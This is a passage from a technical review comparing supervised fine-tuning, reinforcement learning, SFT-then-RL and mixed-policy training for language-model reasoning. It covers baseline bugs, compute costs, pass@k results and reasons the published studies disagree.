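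The Llama result is less certain. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from their own papers, which used a simpler prompt because Llama could not follow the full one. After the corrected SFT stage, Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty. But LUFFY and ReLIFT, which Limozin and colleagues reran, scored about as low as the other methods, so the prompt probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

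### Starting reward and computation

The two-stage models began reinforcement learning with higher training reward than models trained with LUFFY or ReLIFT. Qwen's reward started above 80%, which neither of those methods reached in 500 steps. Llama's started at about 60%, while under LUFFY and ReLIFT it began near zero and never exceeded 30%.

When a mixed-policy method starts from a weak model, it uses much of its compute on groups in which every rollout fails. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) processes each demonstration in a single pass and generates no rollouts.

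The starting rewards are partly due to familiarity, because SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same training problems. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning had plenty of successes to learn from, but scores on new problems are a better measure of the model's ability.

The two-stage method gets more training than the others in this comparison, because it has an SFT stage in addition to the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Limozin and colleagues therefore also tested a short version, with only 50 steps at a learning rate five times higher. It averaged 55.6% in mathematics and 59.2% on the general tests. They estimate that it took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. The short version beat both in mathematics with roughly half the computation. The estimates do not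 cover the full 500-step version, SRFT, Prefix-RFT or HPT.

### How far the corrected result reaches

Limozin and colleagues tested two models from 2024 and trained them only on mathematics. Every training problem came with a verified solution by a much stronger model, which suits SFT well. The team reran only two of the five mixed-policy methods, once each, and copied the other scores from the original papers.

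Copying published scores probably did not favour SFT-then-RL. LUFFY averaged 46.3% when Limozin and colleagues reran it and 48.4% when Zhong and colleagues did, both below the published 50.1%. Chance is also unlikely to explain SFT-then-RL's lead, since three complete runs of it differed by only a few tenths of a point.

More importantly, nobody in this comparison applied mixed-policy training to a model that had already gone through proper SFT. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that this might bring further gains, so the methods could still be useful as a second stage. Their results show that the published comparisons were unfair and that these methods are poor substitutes for an SFT stage when good demonstrations are plentiful.

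The corrected comparison also leaves out pass@k. Zhong and colleagues measured it on the 2025 AIME and found that SFT did slightly better than LUFFY and MOER with up to 16 attempts per problem. The mixed-policy models were ahead from 32 attempts onwards, and at 256 they reached 66.7% against 60.5% for SFT, a difference of about two problems on a 30-problem test. The paper gives no curve for SFT-then-RL, and its SFT model was the weak one from the earlier comparisons.

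### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

If SFT helps mainly by making rewards reachable, a model with enough pretraining should not need it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining is enough. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. They trained each checkpoint with GRPO alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by GRPO, continuing each run until it stopped improving.

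On the GSM8K word problems, GRPO alone raised the pass@1 of a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, GRPO alone matched SFT-then-RL and had a higher pass@1 than SFT alone. The SFT runs in this comparison used one demonstration per problem.

This fits the theory of coverage. At a success rate of 2%, about 48% of groups of 32 rollouts contain at least one success. The starting rate was probably lower, because Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model trained without those examples.

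At checkpoints before 10 billion tokens, whether a run succeeded depended on luck, and the reported scores come from runs that worked. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems stayed near 0.1, which is the reward for correct format alone. The training reward was almost the same as in a successful run, so the failure could not be detected from it.

Demonstrations helped again on MATH, a set of harder, competition-level problems, where GRPO alone scored below SFT-then-RL at every checkpoint. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text raised the starting scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining narrowed the gap between the two methods. Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

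Using more demonstrations also changed the ranking. When SFT used all the solutions in the training set, an average of 23 per problem, SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K, and adding reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. Varied demonstrations thus gave the model a range of solutions that it did not find by itself. But SFT lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while GRPO alone left it almost unchanged.

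Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is a side effect of SFT. In their experiments, pass@32 fell slightly when GRPO followed SFT but rose when GRPO started from a pretraining checkpoint. But they tested at most 32 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than that to overtake the trained ones. Yue and colleagues also saw sharpening in models trained directly from base models, so a separate SFT stage cannot be the only cause.

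### Averaging the two updates

Bansal and colleagues also tried a simple form of mixed-policy training. At each step, two optimizers start from the same parameters, and one calculates an update from rewarded rollouts while the other calculates one from demonstrations. The model's parameters then change by the average of the two updates. Each optimizer scales its updates using its own running record of past gradients, so large gradients from one method don't shrink the other's updates.

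Averaging gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint among methods that used one demonstration per problem, but it had a lower pass@1 than GRPO alone or SFT alone. It preserved general abilities about as well as GRPO alone. These results are narrower than the abstract's claim that the method beat all the others on every metric.

This is still evidence that a single mixed stage can beat two stages on one measure. The researchers knew about the faulty baselines and ran their own SFT in verl. The result does not contradict the corrected comparison by Limozin and colleagues, which measured accuracy on single attempts. A developer who can check many attempts and keep a correct one might prefer the averaged model, but its lower pass@1 is a disadvantage for a user who sees only one answer.

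### Results by model size

The experiments with UFT by Liu and colleagues show how much the ranking can depend on the starting model. These are the averages over nine benchmarks, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT-then-RL | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.55 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 7.28 | 9.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.29 | 9.36 | 16.08 | 11.70 | 22.23 |
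| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.13 | 15.25 | 32.15 | 17.34 | 30.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.80 | 3.29 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 4.79 | 3.72 |

On the smallest Qwen model, UFT and SFT-then-RL both beat SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone. On the 3B version, reinforcement learning alone did best, UFT came close, and SFT-then-RL barely improved on the original model. UFT was the safer choice across the Qwen models because it never fell far behind the best method. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, it scored below SFT-then-RL and slightly below SFT alone.

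The larger Qwen models did poorly with two-stage training because the SFT stage harmed them. It cut the 1.5B model's score on GSM8K from 61.0% to 29.7%, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 30.0%. The demonstrations were solutions written by people, and the models trained on them five times. Limozin and colleagues list UFT among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking. Liu and colleagues based their experiments on verl, so the DeepSpeed bug is an unlikely cause, but early versions of verl had the averaging bug.

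### Code, images and agents

Outside mathematics, there is less evidence, but it favours mixed-policy training more. Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same data and a budget of about 1.2 billion tokens for each. Over two sets of programming problems, SFT alone averaged 73.4% and SFT-then-RL 75.9%. CHORD, SRFT, LUFFY and HPT scored between 77.4% and 78.6%, and their own method, GAC, scored 81.2%. On the AMC mathematics problems, the same four methods beat SFT-then-RL by 3.4 to 5.0 points.

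These results are averages of three runs, and they directly conflict with those of Limozin and colleagues. But Hu and colleagues used 5,000 demonstrations instead of 46,000, which gives an SFT stage much less data to learn from. Zhong and colleagues also tested code, where MOER solved 38.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench and LUFFY solved 33.8%. They included no two-stage model, so this result doesn't show whether one stage is better than two.

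For problems with images, Yu and colleagues compared SFT-then-RL with each method alone. The combination beat SFT alone on all four models. With GRPO, it beat reinforcement learning alone by 3.3 to 4.5 points on the three weaker models, but by only 1.0 point on the strongest. Yu and colleagues ran their SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging bug and, in some configurations, the DeepSpeed bug. If either affected these runs, the true benefit of SFT would be larger than measured.

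Fewer direct tests have involved agents. In *BuggyMLE*, reinforcement learning after SFT greatly improved code repair, but there was no run without SFT to compare against. The search agents trained with action plans beat SFT-then-RL on two of four tests and lost on the other two. The survey by Jiang and colleagues found that application studies increasingly used combined training from 2023 to 2025. This shows that developers consider the combination worthwhile, but the survey does not measure how much reward it adds.

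The table brings the main results together, in per cent. A blank cell means that the study did not test that option:

| Study | Model and task | SFT alone | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT-then-RL | Best mixed-policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limozin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 52.2 | | 57.0 | 53.2 (SRFT) |
| Limozin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 33.9 | | 43.7 | 21.5 (HPT) |
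| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 44.1 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 49.1 (MOER) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 55.9 | 52.1 | 58.4 | 67.2 (GAC) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 73.4 | | 75.9 | 81.2 (GAC) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, nine benchmarks | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 (UFT) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, nine benchmarks | 15.3 | 32.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 (UFT) |
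| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, images, DAPO | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 | |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images, DAPO | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | |

SFT-then-RL beat SFT alone in every row. It also beat RL alone in most rows that include both, and the exceptions were among the stronger models. Results vary most on whether one mixed stage is better than two separate ones.

### Why the results conflict

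The disagreement comes partly from differences in the starting models, since stronger models need less help from SFT to earn rewards. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without any demonstrations, did almost as well as DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME.

A model's strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was good enough at mathematics to learn from rewards alone and still seems to have gained a great deal from SFT. Its demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a far better reasoner, and the dataset's creators had removed solutions with wrong answers. In the UFT and POPE experiments, human-written solutions made stronger models worse, probably because the solutions differ too much from the models' own style of reasoning.

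The number of demonstrations may also matter. With 46,000 good ones, a separate SFT stage can teach the model most of what a mixed stage would. With only 5,000, the model may not learn enough before reinforcement learning begins, and continuing imitation during the second stage could make up for it. This is a plausible reading of Hu and colleagues' results, but none of these studies varied the number of demonstrations while comparing single-stage with two-stage training.

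Problem difficulty has a similar effect to model strength, since a problem is hard only relative to the model attempting it. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the same checkpoints needed no demonstrations for grade-school problems but benefited from them on competition problems. The average score on an easy benchmark can therefore hide a benefit on the hardest problems, where the case for demonstrations is strongest.

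Tuning can outweigh all of these factors. When Zhong and colleagues reran TRAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed and the model averaged 2.0%, compared with 19.0% before training. They attribute this to too many demonstrations, which could make up half of a group. In the same reruns, CHORD scored 3.0 points below SFT-then-RL, but Hu and colleagues found it 4.1 points above SFT-then-RL on AMC. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so a lead of a few points in a single paper is weak evidence that its method is better.

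Finally, the studies hold different quantities fixed. Limozin and colleagues gave each method 500 steps of reinforcement learning, and the two-stage model also had SFT beforehand. Hu and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens, so tokens spent on SFT left fewer for reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues trained until improvement stopped, which removes the advantage of a method that only learns faster. The 50-step run is the best evidence that SFT-then-RL can outperform mixed-policy methods with limited compute, but it covers only one model and compares compute with only two of those methods.
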